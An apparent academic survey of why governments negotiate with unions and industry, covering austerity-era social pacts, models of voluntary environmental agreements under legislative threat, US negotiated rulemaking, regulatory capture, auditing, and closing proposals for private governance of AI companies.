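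Neither explanation fits the differences between Portugal, Ireland and Italy well. *Reassuring the Markets* (Tassinari, 2025) reports that tax rises and spending cuts averaged 4.93 per cent of GDP in Portugal between 2009 and 2014, 3.79 per cent in Ireland and 2.88 per cent in Italy. Portugal made the largest adjustment and reached two national agreements on labour market reform. Italy had the smallest adjustment and the highest union membership of the three, but its governments passed every major labour market and pension reform of the period without formal negotiation.

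National averages obscure some evidence for Culpepper and Regan, however. In Ireland, 59 per cent of public employees belonged to a union, compared with 19 per cent of private employees, and the government kept negotiating over public sector pay. Under the Croke Park agreement of 2010, the unions promised industrial peace and help with restructuring, and the government promised no further pay cuts and no compulsory redundancies. The government reformed the labour market and pensions, where the unions could do less damage, without visible negotiations.

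### Negotiation as a signal to lenders

To explain the differences, Tassinari argues that a government close to default chooses between negotiation and confrontation partly for the impression each will make abroad. Such a government has to convince lenders that it will carry out the reforms it has promised. Her evidence includes 73 interviews with officials, union representatives and employers' representatives, which she conducted in 2017 and 2018.

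The theory has two conditions, both taken from research on signalling. The signal must require a sacrifice, because a government that did not mean to reform could easily send one that required none. It must also be realistic, so that lenders believe the reform will happen. A government can show resolve either by making a deal with a powerful union, which takes time and concessions, or by defying it, which risks strikes and lost votes. If the unions are weak, neither course is strong evidence of resolve.

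The choice then depends on whether ministers believe negotiation delivers reform. Tassinari rates that belief as high if at least two of three conditions hold: past pacts brought liberalising reforms without large concessions, at least half of the major unions favour cooperation, and the parties roughly agree on what is needed.

| | Unions can block or disrupt reform | Unions have little power to block it |
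|---|---|---|
| Ministers think negotiation delivers reform | Public negotiation: Portuguese labour market policy, 2011–12; Irish public sector pay | Quiet talks or quiet legislation: Portuguese labour market policy, 2013–14 |
| Ministers think negotiation obstructs reform | Public confrontation: Italian pensions and labour law | Quiet talks or quiet legislation: Irish pensions and labour market policy |

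In March 2011, as the interest rate on Portugal's debt climbed, its Socialist minority government reached an agreement with the employers and the moderate union confederation, UGT. A UGT official said the aim was to show the world that Portugal could reform without foreign intervention. The agreement did not prevent a €78 billion bailout that spring. The centre-right coalition that took over had a majority and at first acted alone, but in January 2012 it too signed an agreement with UGT. The union settled mainly for a promise of future involvement. The former head of Portugal's Economic and Social Council called the 2012 agreement "a show for Europe". Once interest rates began to fall, the government went beyond the agreement on its own authority.

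Italian ministers believed that the pacts of the 1990s had held back reform. Mario Monti, a former European commissioner who became prime minister in November 2011, had a pension reform drawn up in two weeks. The next year he changed the law on dismissals without the unions' agreement, although one of the three main confederations, CISL, was willing to support the change publicly. His labour minister recalled that he wanted her to be tougher with the unions to impress the *Financial Times*. Matteo Renzi's government also declined CISL's cooperation on its labour reform in 2014 and passed it despite a general strike.

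The Italian refusals are the best evidence for Tassinari's theory, since a government that only wanted consent would presumably have taken it when a union offered it. But a simpler explanation is that CISL's signature may have been worth little at home as well, because the union could not speak for the other two confederations and an earlier agreement without the largest of them had failed.

Portugal is harder to interpret. Both agreements came within four months of a general strike, so fear of unrest alone would explain them about as well. Tassinari replies that ministers feared the unrest because of how lenders would interpret it, and her interviews support this. But the officials she interviewed were speaking years later, and may have preferred to remember their deals as protecting the country's reputation.

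She also acknowledges that her research cannot establish whether lenders noticed the signals. One episode suggests they may have. In May 2013, when Irish union members rejected a second public sector agreement, the interest rate on Irish government bonds rose relative to Germany's. The government drafted a law that would let it change pay and conditions unilaterally, and the unions signed a revised deal in July.

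The wider European record supports the narrower conclusion that economic pressure alone does not produce pacts. *The Role of Social Partners in Managing Europe's Great Recession* (Ebbinghaus and Weishaupt, 2022) combines eight country studies with a comparison of 29 countries. Governments in the countries worst hit by the crisis seldom involved unions and employers much, except in Portugal. Involvement was more common where the recession was milder and politics and labour relations favoured it. In the Netherlands, for example, unions and employers agreed on wage moderation in 2009 in return for unemployment insurance for part-time employees. This pattern fits Baccaro's argument that parties need something to trade to reach a deal.

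### The pandemic and the return of inflation

In 2020 governments suddenly needed help with practical matters such as making workplaces safe and keeping people in their jobs. Brandl, in *The cooperation between business organizations, trade unions and the state*, quotes someone who said that it had "never been easier" for unions and employers' organisations to influence governments. But Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, reports that governments took many decisions too quickly for proper consultation, and that unions and employers thought most governments could have done much better. The disruption was fairly small where permanent three-way bodies already existed. Urgency therefore seems to be less of an obstacle when the parties do not have to set up negotiations from scratch.

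High inflation in 2022 made wage restraint valuable again. That July the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, brought unions and employers together for talks on rising prices. His government later exempted one-off payments of up to €3,000 per worker from tax and social contributions, so that employers could compensate staff while giving smaller permanent pay rises. The European Central Bank was raising interest rates at the time, and on Hassel's account this threat should have reduced the government's need to pay for restraint.

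Portuguese governments signed agreements on wages with employers and the union confederation UGT in October 2022 and October 2024. The first government had a parliamentary majority and the second did not, so weakness in parliament cannot explain both agreements. Neither government was under the kind of market pressure that Tassinari's theory requires. A better explanation is probably that Portugal had a long record of such agreements and UGT was usually willing to sign. A handful of cases like these suggest that it is too early to say pacts have ended, though they are too few to show a general revival.

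### What the accounts share and where they differ

All of these accounts assume that a government negotiates only with a party that can harm or help it. The harm may be a strike, a lost election or pay claims that drive up unemployment, and the help may be wage restraint or a signature that reassures voters or lenders. But power does not guarantee a party a place in the negotiations. If Tassinari is right, Italian ministers excluded the unions partly because they were strong enough that publicly defeating them would impress people abroad.

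The accounts make different predictions when only one circumstance changes:

- **A government with a safe majority fears the next election.** Baccaro and Simoni would expect it to impose an unpopular reform alone. Hamann and Kelly would expect it to offer a pact if it thought the unions' signature would save votes.
- **The central bank becomes more clearly determined to fight inflation.** Hassel would expect unions to accept wage restraint for less. The other accounts give no reason for the price to fall while the unions' capacity to disrupt stays the same.
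- **Lenders stop worrying about a country's debt.** Tassinari would expect governments to lose interest in both showpiece agreements and showpiece confrontations.
- **Unions regain members and public trust.** Culpepper and Regan would expect offers to return, whatever the government's majority.

Several of these circumstances usually change at once. In early 2011, Portugal's government had no majority, faced a united union movement and was running out of affordable credit, so most of the theories would have predicted that it would offer a pact.

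## How the threat of a law makes an agreement possible

In the cases so far, unions got a say because they could damage a government or make its reforms more credible. When a government negotiates with industry, the threat more often comes from the government, as in Hassel's account of tight money. The legislative threat is the chance that the government will ask parliament for a law, and get it, if the two sides reach no agreement or the firms break one. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy.

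Economists explain how the threat of a law leads to an agreement by looking at cases where nobody knows whether the law will pass. A government that is sure of passing its law has no reason to accept less, and a firm has no reason to offer anything if the law is sure to fail. Most of this work is about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any conduct that is costly for a firm and useful to the public.

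### A milder deal that is certain

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator bargains with one polluting firm. If they fail to agree, a law passes with probability *p*; otherwise the firm carries on as before. Let *q* be the cut in pollution under the agreement and *L* the cut that the law would require. *C* is the firm's cost, and *U* is the net benefit to society after subtracting that cost. In its simplest form, the bargain has to meet two conditions:

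$$C(q) \le p \times C(L)$$

$$U(q) \ge p \times U(L)$$

A firm signs only if the agreement costs no more than it expects to pay by refusing, which is the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The regulator signs only if the agreement brings at least as much benefit as it can expect from trying to get the law passed.

A firm and a government can both prefer an agreement to the threat of a law because each extra tonne of pollution usually costs more to remove than the last. Suppose a law would require a cut of 100 tonnes and has an even chance of passing. A certain cut of 50 tonnes would cost the firm less than half as much as a cut of 100, since the firm could use only its cheapest measures. It would also bring society more than half of the net benefit. Both sides would therefore choose an agreed cut of 50 tonnes over an even chance of a law requiring 100.

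In an earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli report that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one firm. The cut in pollution is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut may reach the best level for society. This could happen, for example, if the firm is free to choose its own methods and so makes the cut for less than the law would cost it.

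The finding that an agreement always exists holds even if the law has only a one per cent chance of passing. There is still a deal that suits both sides, but the firm does very little under it. A signed agreement therefore does not prove that the government's threat was serious.

The government must also be willing to carry out its threat. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, assumes that firms ignore any threat that would leave the government worse off if carried out. A minister who threatens to close an industry is bluffing if the closure would hurt her more than the pollution does. In the two conditions, *L* must therefore be the law that the government would actually pursue, which may be milder than the harshest one it could threaten.

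### How a firm can weaken the threat

Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given. In Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), the regulator can raise it through effort, such as gathering evidence and persuading legislators. That effort uses resources and takes the regulator away from other useful policies. How much effort is worthwhile depends on how much the law would improve matters, and the firm can reduce that improvement by cleaning up a little beforehand. Economists call voluntary action pre-emption when its purpose is to make a law less likely or weaker.

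Their model has three stages:

1. **Self-regulation.** The firm cuts pollution by an amount *r* on its own.
2. **Agreement.** The regulator and the firm bargain over a total cut *q*. If they agree, the firm makes the cut and the regulator gives up the law.
3. **Legislation.** If they disagree, the regulator chooses how hard to push for a law. The law passes with probability *p*. If it fails, the cut stays at *r*.

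The two conditions now have to allow for the firm's early action and for the regulator's cost of legislating, written as *γ(p)*:

$$C(q) \le p\,C(L) + (1-p)\,C(r)$$

$$U(q) \ge p\,U(L) + (1-p)\,U(r) - \gamma(p)$$

The firm compares the cost of an agreement with the cost it would expect to bear without one. Without an agreement, it would bear the cost of the law if the law passed, and otherwise only the cost of what it has already volunteered. The regulator compares the public benefit in the same way, but subtracts the effort of getting the law passed from the benefit it expects without an agreement. An agreement saves that effort, which gives the regulator a further reason to settle.

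A hypothetical example shows how early action affects the bargain. Let the net benefit of a cut *q* be *U(q) = q − q²/2*, the firm's cost *C(q) = q²/2* and the regulator's cost of legislating *p²/2*. The best cut for society is then *q* = 1, which the law would require. The regulator pushes for the law until a little more effort costs as much as it gains, so here *p* equals *U(1) − U(r)*.

Suppose first that the firm does nothing in advance. The law would raise the net benefit from 0 to 0.5, so the regulator chooses *p* = 0.5. The law would cost the firm 0.5, so its expected cost is 0.25 and it will accept any cut up to 0.707. The regulator expects a benefit of 0.25 from legislating, minus 0.125 for the effort, so it will accept any cut of at least 0.134.

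Suppose the firm first cuts 0.3 on its own. That already brings a net benefit of 0.255, so the law would add only 0.245, and *p* falls to 0.245. The firm's expected cost drops from 0.25 to 0.156, and it will no longer accept a cut above 0.559. The regulator's minimum rises to 0.344, because it now keeps the 0.3 cut even if the law fails.

| Firm's early cut (*r*) | Chance of a law (*p*) | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the firm accepts |
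|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.707 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.344 | 0.559 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.703 | 0.716 |

A regulator with all the bargaining power can push the firm to the top of the range. If the firm has already volunteered a cleanup of 0.3, the total cleanup the regulator can get falls from 0.707 to 0.559, and the net benefit to society falls from 0.457 to 0.403.

The last row shows that a firm can volunteer too much. An early cut of 0.7 makes a law very unlikely, but the firm bears most of the cost whether or not a law passes, and it agrees to slightly more than if it had done nothing. In this example, the firm does best with an early cut of about 0.36, which brings the agreement down to 0.555.

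Pre-emption also depends on the two sides' bargaining power. If the firm had all of it, the agreement would be at the bottom of the range, and volunteering 0.3 would raise it from 0.134 to 0.344, so the firm would do better to wait. Fleckinger and Glachant prove more generally that the firm acts early only if the regulator's bargaining power is above a certain threshold. In the model, then, voluntary action before negotiations is a sign that the firm expects a tough regulator. The regulator still gains from being tough, because the stricter agreement outweighs the effect of the firm's early action.

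### Whether to rule out agreements in advance

Early action has the opposite effect if the regulator cannot negotiate and can only push for a law. In the example, a voluntary cut of 0.3 then raises the expected net benefit from 0.125 to 0.285. If the regulator pushed for the law as hard as it would have without the cut, it would still be better off, because society keeps the 0.3 if the law fails. It would push less hard only if that raised the expected net benefit further.

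Fleckinger and Glachant therefore asked whether governments should ban such agreements. Their answer again depends on bargaining power. If the firm has all of it, the firm in the example agrees to a cut of 0.134, which is worth 0.125 to society. If agreements were banned, the same firm would voluntarily make a cut of about 0.36 to make a law less likely, and the expected benefit to society would be 0.31. If the regulator has all the power, the agreement is worth 0.40 to society, so a ban would do harm.

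A ban on negotiations would have to come from a rule that the regulator cannot change. If the regulator only promised not to negotiate, it would be tempted to break the promise once the firm had made its early cut, because a deal would then suit both sides. The ban would be most useful to regulators with little bargaining power.

The warning about early action assumes that the regulator's effort affects whether a law passes. Fleckinger and Glachant also consider a case where a law is certain to pass and the regulator's effort affects only how strict it is. Early voluntary action then makes no difference to welfare, and a firm that expects to negotiate doesn't take any. The warning still holds when the firm lobbies against the law, and they argue that it also holds if the regulator can influence both the law's chances of passing and its strictness. It therefore matters most where the main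 difficulty is passing any law at all.

### When the attempt to legislate comes first

Lyon and Maxwell reach the opposite conclusion about early action. In their model, which they circulated in 2000 and published in 2003, the moves come in a different order:

1. The firms in an industry decide how many of them will install a clean technology at their own expense.
2. The regulator sees the result and decides whether to propose a pollution tax. Making the proposal has a fixed cost, and Congress is less likely to pass the tax the more the industry stands to lose from it.
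3. If there is no tax, the regulator can offer a public voluntary programme, which works like a small subsidy for firms that install the technology.

In this model, early action benefits the industry only if it persuades the regulator to drop the tax. A well-meaning regulator drops it only when the industry has done enough to leave society better off than another attempt at legislation would. So society gains whenever the industry pre-empts the tax. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that competition authorities should not prosecute industries for coordinating early action.

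However, a stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary action. If proposing the tax is very difficult for the regulator, there will be no tax and the firms do nothing. As proposing it becomes easier, a little voluntary action is enough at first to make the regulator drop the idea, but then the firms have to do more and more. Past a certain point, doing enough to avoid the tax is no longer worthwhile, and the firms abruptly stop volunteering. Segerson and Miceli's finding that a more likely law generally leads to a larger cut applies to a firm negotiating with the regulator, but not to an industry that has to persuade the regulator in advance.

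The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that acts early gets a milder agreement later. Lyon and Maxwell's model has no negotiation between the firms' early action and the tax, so that action has to satisfy the regulator by itself. When Fleckinger and Glachant remove the negotiating stage from their own model, they get the same answer as Lyon and Maxwell. The agreement in their model also depends on a threat, which they consider more realistic for Europe and Japan than the subsidy in Lyon and Maxwell's. How a government should respond to voluntary action therefore depends partly on whether it plans to negotiate afterwards.

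Lyon and Maxwell included the subsidy because many American programmes began without a serious threat. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers helped organise an alliance of 1,400 lobbies against the plan, and the White House withdrew it when it faced defeat in the Senate. The climate plan that followed in October relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, complained that the plan offered "no prospect of hammers or sticks" if those failed.

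None of the Environmental Protection Agency officials whom Lyon and Maxwell interviewed mentioned a legislative threat as important in creating the programmes. They said the agency typically used the programmes where it had no legal authority to regulate. A case study of Johnson & Johnson found that the company joined several of them mainly for practical help, such as case studies of energy savings and a database of electric motors. One company and a few officials are thin evidence, but they show that firms will join a programme without a threat behind it. Such a firm may do little more than it would have found profitable anyway.

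A subsidy programme can also do harm. Firms will spend money to head off a tax but not a subsidy, so a regulator that offers the programme in place of a tax it could have proposed loses whatever the firms would have done to avoid the tax. That loss can be greater than what the programme achieves.

### Lobbying and broken promises

Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the law would be ideal but may fail to pass, and that the firm will keep to the agreement. Glachant had already questioned both assumptions in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004). In that paper, the polluter offers campaign contributions to a legislator, who weighs them against the public's welfare when deciding how strict the law should be. The resulting law is weaker than the ideal one.

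But the firm has to make the contributions to get that weaker law, so it will accept an agreement that is stricter than the law, as long as the agreement costs less than the law and the contributions together. If firms always kept their promises, an agreement would always do better than the law in this model, though it would still fall short of the best level. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reaches a similar result for a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby over whether the law passes.

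In practice almost no agreement has legal force. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and the punishment arrives late. The firm keeps the promise if

$$C(q) \le \delta \times [C(L) + x]$$

Here *x* is what the firm would spend on contributions, and *δ* is the weight it gives to a future cost compared with the same cost today. A firm with a low *δ* cares little about the future and will sign almost any agreement, because even one it means to break postpones the law.

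Suppose the cost function is the one from the earlier example, the best cut is again 1, and the legislator gives equal weight to welfare and contributions. The law then requires a cut of 0.5 and costs the firm 0.25, half of it in contributions. If the firm could not break an agreement, it would accept a cut of up to 0.707. With *δ* at 0.9, it keeps its promise only for cuts up to 0.671, which is still better than the 0.5 under the law. With *δ* at 0.4, the limit falls to 0.447, so the regulator would do better to legislate.

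Lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening it gives firms less reason to comply. In *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), Glachant concludes that agreements without legal force can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily, and he recommends using them selectively.

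The conclusion is uncomfortable for governments. They would rely on unenforceable promises from the industries with the most influence over the legislature, on the ground that any law those industries faced would be poor. They would also have to judge how patient a firm is, and an impatient firm has a strong incentive to pretend to be patient.

### Going around the legislature

The regulators discussed so far all want what is best for the public, and the legislature obstructs them. Hansen is concerned instead that a government may choose a negotiated agreement to avoid compromising with opposition parties, since such agreements normally leave the legislature out. He takes the legislature's priorities as the best available estimate of the public interest, because divided power and open debate help to keep special interests in check.

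In Hansen's model, a government that shares the legislature's priorities signs an agreement only when industry can do the job more cheaply than public agencies could. Everyone gains from such an agreement, including the legislature. If their priorities differ, the government and the firms may both gain from an agreement that raises the cost of removing each tonne of pollution. If the government is friendlier to industry than the legislature is, it can accept a lower target. If it is greener, it can secure a larger cut in pollution by giving up tax revenue that the legislature wanted. Both kinds of agreement leave the public worse off by Hansen's measure.

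In the basic version of the model, letting the legislature veto agreements prevents those that are bad for the public. The veto works less well when politicians want to avoid criticism. An industry association that has signed an agreement, like a union that has signed a pact, can't credibly attack it. This protects legislators from criticism too, so they may approve an agreement that is bad for the public.

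Hansen later looked for signs of these motives in real agreements. For *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements* (2005), he held telephone interviews with researchers who had studied 19 agreements between governments and industry associations. In 13 cases, the researchers thought it was clear that the government would have regulated if the agreement had failed. They were unsure in three and gave no answer in three. This reasonably supports the idea that a legislative threat lies behind most agreements of this type, though the evidence is the researchers' opinions of what would have happened.

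The interviews gave little evidence that governments were evading their opponents in parliament. Opposition parties disapproved of using an agreement in only three of the 16 cases with an answer. Environmental groups disapproved in nine of 17, and stronger groups approved less (a correlation of −0.86). Hansen thinks governments may have been shifting blame. A government that fears criticism from environmental groups can announce an ambitious target and let industry take the blame for missing it. The government and industry may both expect from the start to miss the target.

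He does not consider the results conclusive because the sample was small and unrepresentative. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that strong environmental groups may dislike agreements because they could have won more from a law.

Hansen and Glachant make different assumptions about whether the legislature or ministers come closer to the public interest, so their models can't settle that question. If industry money distorts the law, the legislature's wishes are a poor measure of welfare, and bypassing it with an agreement may help. But if ministers are the ones too close to industry, an agreement removes a useful check on them.

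### What the models assume

All of these models except Hansen's rely on the assumption that the regulator means well. Fleckinger and Glachant admit that a critic could take their reasoning to the absurd conclusion that, if agreements with a wise regulator are always better than an uncertain law, the best policy would be to abolish Congress. They reply that real agreements are also imperfect, for example because firms break them, and that allowing for this would limit the cases in which an agreement makes sense. They keep the assumption because they want to find the best policy for a regulator who seeks the public good. That is a legitimate aim, but their results therefore cannot show that actual agreements serve the public.

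The models also mostly assume that the regulator knows what a cut would cost, but the firm usually knows more and gains by exaggerating the cost. In the worked example, a regulator who believed that cuts cost twice as much as they do would think the best level was 0.5 instead of 1, and would ask for less even with a strong threat of a law.

The government can reduce this problem. Segerson and Wu (2003) study pollution that runs off farmland and is hard to trace to a particular farm. The government sets a goal and threatens a tax based on pollution in the surrounding environment if voluntary efforts fall short. They show that this threat can lead farmers to choose the cheapest way of reaching the goal, even if the government doesn't know each farm's costs. However, the government still needs some idea of the total cost to choose the goal.

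Finally, the basic models treat industry as a single firm, or as an association whose members already agree. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that a threat against a whole industry gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to the others.

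## Whether negotiation gives governments expertise and speed

Even a government that could pass any law it liked would have a reason to negotiate, because firms know more about costs than it does. Most of the models of legislative threat leave this out. A chemical company's engineers know which valves leak and what better ones cost, while an official has to work this out from whatever information the company supplies. The company must also carry out the policy, so it may notice an unworkable requirement before it becomes law.

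The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1985) argues that negotiation gives agencies a more accurate idea of costs and benefits than they can get from the voluminous records of adversarial hearings. Negotiation also promises the affected parties more control over the content of the rules, so the government gives them influence in exchange for better information.

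A rule can also go out of date before it has done much good. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of several laws and bills that used a technical threshold to decide which AI models to regulate. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could make models much better at reasoning. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most capable.

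### When a biased expert is worth listening to

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how legislatures decide how much to leave to the executive. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argue that legislators weigh the risk of deciding on poor information against the risk of giving power to someone with different aims. They found that Congress left the executive more discretion in technically complex fields, and less when the other party held the presidency. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of laws to measure how much legislators had limited the executive's discretion. Legislators wrote longer and more detailed laws when they disagreed with the people who would carry them out, provided they had the capacity to write them.

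The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose the right cut in some pollutant is 30, 60 or 90 per cent, each equally likely, and only the firm knows which. If the government decides alone, its best choice is 60, which misses the right level by 20 points on average. Suppose also that the firm always wants a cut 10 points smaller than the right one. If the government lets the firm choose, the cut will be only 10 points off.

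The government can do better still by asking the firm what cut is right and then making the decision itself. Suppose the right cut is 60 and the firm would prefer 50. If the firm reported 30, the government would set the cut at 30, which is further from 50 than 60 is. The firm therefore tells the truth, and the government sets the right cut.

A firm that wants a cut 20 points too small would report 30 when the right cut is 60. But the government can still find out whether the right cut is 90 or something lower. If the firm says "lower", the government requires 45, halfway between the remaining possibilities of 30 and 60. A firm that knows the right cut is 90 wants 70, which is closer to 90 than to 45, so it has no reason to lie. If the firm wants a cut 30 points too small, it will always say "lower", and the government should ignore it.

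| How far the firm's preferred cut falls short | Average miss if the government decides alone | If the firm decides | If the government asks, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 points | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 points | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The last column is too optimistic, because with only three possible levels, any lie must be large. A real firm can misstate an estimate by a few points, in which case letting it decide can work better than asking it. But the general pattern holds, since Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that advice becomes vaguer as the adviser's interests move away from the decision-maker's.

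The government's own knowledge matters as much as the firm's bias. If the government could narrow the possible levels to 45, 60 and 75, it could choose 60 itself and miss by 10 points on average. Letting a firm with a 10-point bias decide would then no longer improve the result.

### How negotiated rulemaking works

The US government has tested the informational argument through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a regulation together with the people it will affect. Agencies normally write the draft themselves and then invite comments, a process that critics in the 1970s thought too adversarial. As Schuck and Kochevar recount in *Reg Neg Redux* (2014), Schuck had proposed supervised bargaining as an alternative in 1979. Harter (1982) worked the idea up into a detailed procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration tried it first, in 1983, on limits to pilots' working hours,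 and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The head of the agency decides whether the rule is suitable. It should affect a limited number of identifiable interests, whose representatives seem likely to agree within a fixed time.
2. The agency publishes its plan and a proposed list of committee members. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat.
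3. The committee meets in public, often with a neutral chair. It normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency.
4. The members try to agree on a text. Agreement must be unanimous unless they all accept a looser standard.
5. The agency normally publishes the agreed text as its draft, takes comments from the public and issues a final rule.

The committee's text does not bind anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), the agency may drop or change it, and groups on the committee may oppose the rule they helped write. The courts review the final rule as strictly as any other.

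### Duration and lawsuits

Supporters of negotiation promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both claims on the 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed by the end of 1996. To test speed, he compared them with the more substantial EPA rules covered by an earlier study. That study had concluded that negotiation saved 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick.

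| | Negotiated rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median duration | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all EPA rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

The apparent saving of about three months may not be real. Coglianese counted from the date the agency announced that it would negotiate, which leaves out months of preparation. The average also excludes three negotiations that were still unfinished. If the agency had completed them at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days.

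Negotiation did little to speed up rulemaking, partly because it was added to the ordinary procedure. The agency still had to take comments and write a final rule, and its managers spent far more time on a negotiated rule than on an ordinary one. A non-binding agreement with companies can be much quicker because it requires no regulation.

More surprisingly, opponents challenged only about a quarter of EPA rules in court. Congress had acted on the belief that they challenged 80 per cent, a rough estimate that William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, had given in speeches. Negotiation therefore had much less litigation to prevent than its supporters thought.

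Negotiation did not prevent much litigation, either. A committee of oil companies, carmakers and environmental groups negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol that one report called "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, went to court over the release of refiners' data. A trade association of tanker-truck firms, which had no seat, later sued because the rule made its members liable for the quality of the fuel they carried.

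Harter disputed both findings. Freeman and Langbein (2000) report in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that he argued Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. By Harter's own measure, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32 per cent. He added that none of the negotiated rules challenged in court had matched what the committee agreed.

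The average depends heavily on one rule, which protects farmworkers from pesticides and took 2,528 days after one of the parties left the talks. The other 11 rules averaged 876 days, about a fifth less than ordinary rules. But leaving out talks that break down makes negotiation look faster than it is, because an agency can't tell in advance which ones will.

Harter's point about lawsuits is weaker. Coglianese describes a rule on wood furniture coatings for which the committee had agreed to list certain chemicals as of potential concern. Three chemical trade associations challenged that list, so the agreement had moved the conflict to groups outside the committee.

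Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. But the result is evidence against a large reduction in challenges. If negotiation had cut the chance to 20 per cent, as a government review claimed, six or more would be challenged only about one time in fifty.

### What the participants learned

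The time a rule takes and the lawsuits it draws are weak evidence of whether the agency got better information. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations. They later asked the same questions of participants in six ordinary rulemakings, matched to the negotiated ones for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement.

The participants in negotiations reported learning more, rated the final rule more highly and were more satisfied. They named one another as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the agency. Their satisfaction remained higher after Kerwin and Langbein allowed for how much each organisation thought it had gained, so it did not come only from getting what they wanted. Freeman and Langbein conclude that agencies should negotiate more often. They consider acceptance by the affected parties more important than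 speed.

This is decent evidence that people exchange information when they negotiate. It is weaker evidence that the rules were better, because Kerwin and Langbein did not measure the rules' effects, and satisfied participants can agree on a rule that is bad for everyone else. Kerwin and Langbein also found signs that participants kept useful facts to themselves. When participants said that necessary information had been missing, 31 per cent of the explanations they gave were that someone had it but did not share it.

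Officials can also withhold what they know. During talks on leaks from chemical plants, the industry's negotiators overlooked a problem with the rules for compressors. An EPA official later told Coglianese that he had known about the oversight at the time. The industry raised the problem after the talks, in a lawsuit.

Agencies never used the procedure much, issuing 35 negotiated rules out of about 47,600 (0.07 per cent) between 1983 and 1996. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Draft Recommendation* (2017) describes a relative decline in its use by the early 2000s, perhaps partly because agencies had other ways to involve outsiders, such as technical workshops. If a workshop brings out most of the same facts, the need for expertise explains why a government would consult firms, but not why it would let them share the decision. Schuck and Kochevar still see a use for negotiation where the parties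 are easy to identify and willing to compromise, and where the ordinary procedure has become very slow.

### When the expert has an interest

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly obtain regulation for their own benefit. Even without bribery, an agency that relies on companies for its facts may come to see the problem as they do, and the companies know most about the subjects where it most needs help.

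The interviews suggest that negotiated rulemaking made capture no worse. When asked who had too much influence, participants named business in 27 per cent of cases, the EPA itself in 26 per cent and environmental groups in 17 per cent, and the pattern was similar for ordinary rules. Negotiated rulemaking is still easy to criticise because it brings in the interested parties before a draft exists, and some critics cited by the Congressional Research Service thought that it replaced the search for the public interest with a private bargain.

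Participants had very unequal knowledge under either procedure. In the negotiations, big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information, while state governments spent $2,260. A group that can't check what the others say benefits less from a seat on the committee. About 41 per cent of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business representatives.

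Excluding companies would throw away what they know, so governments need ways to check what companies tell them. One is to use outside auditors.

Auditors have the same problem when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

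AI companies keep secret much of what an auditor would need to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors need deep but secure access to this information. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who selects and pays auditors matters a great deal.

### Competing private regulators for AI

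Some proposals would let private bodies write the standards as well as check whether companies meet them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggest that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license the regulators according to whether they achieve them.

Ball proposes a voluntary version in which a developer could submit to a government-authorised private body, which would certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misuse its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

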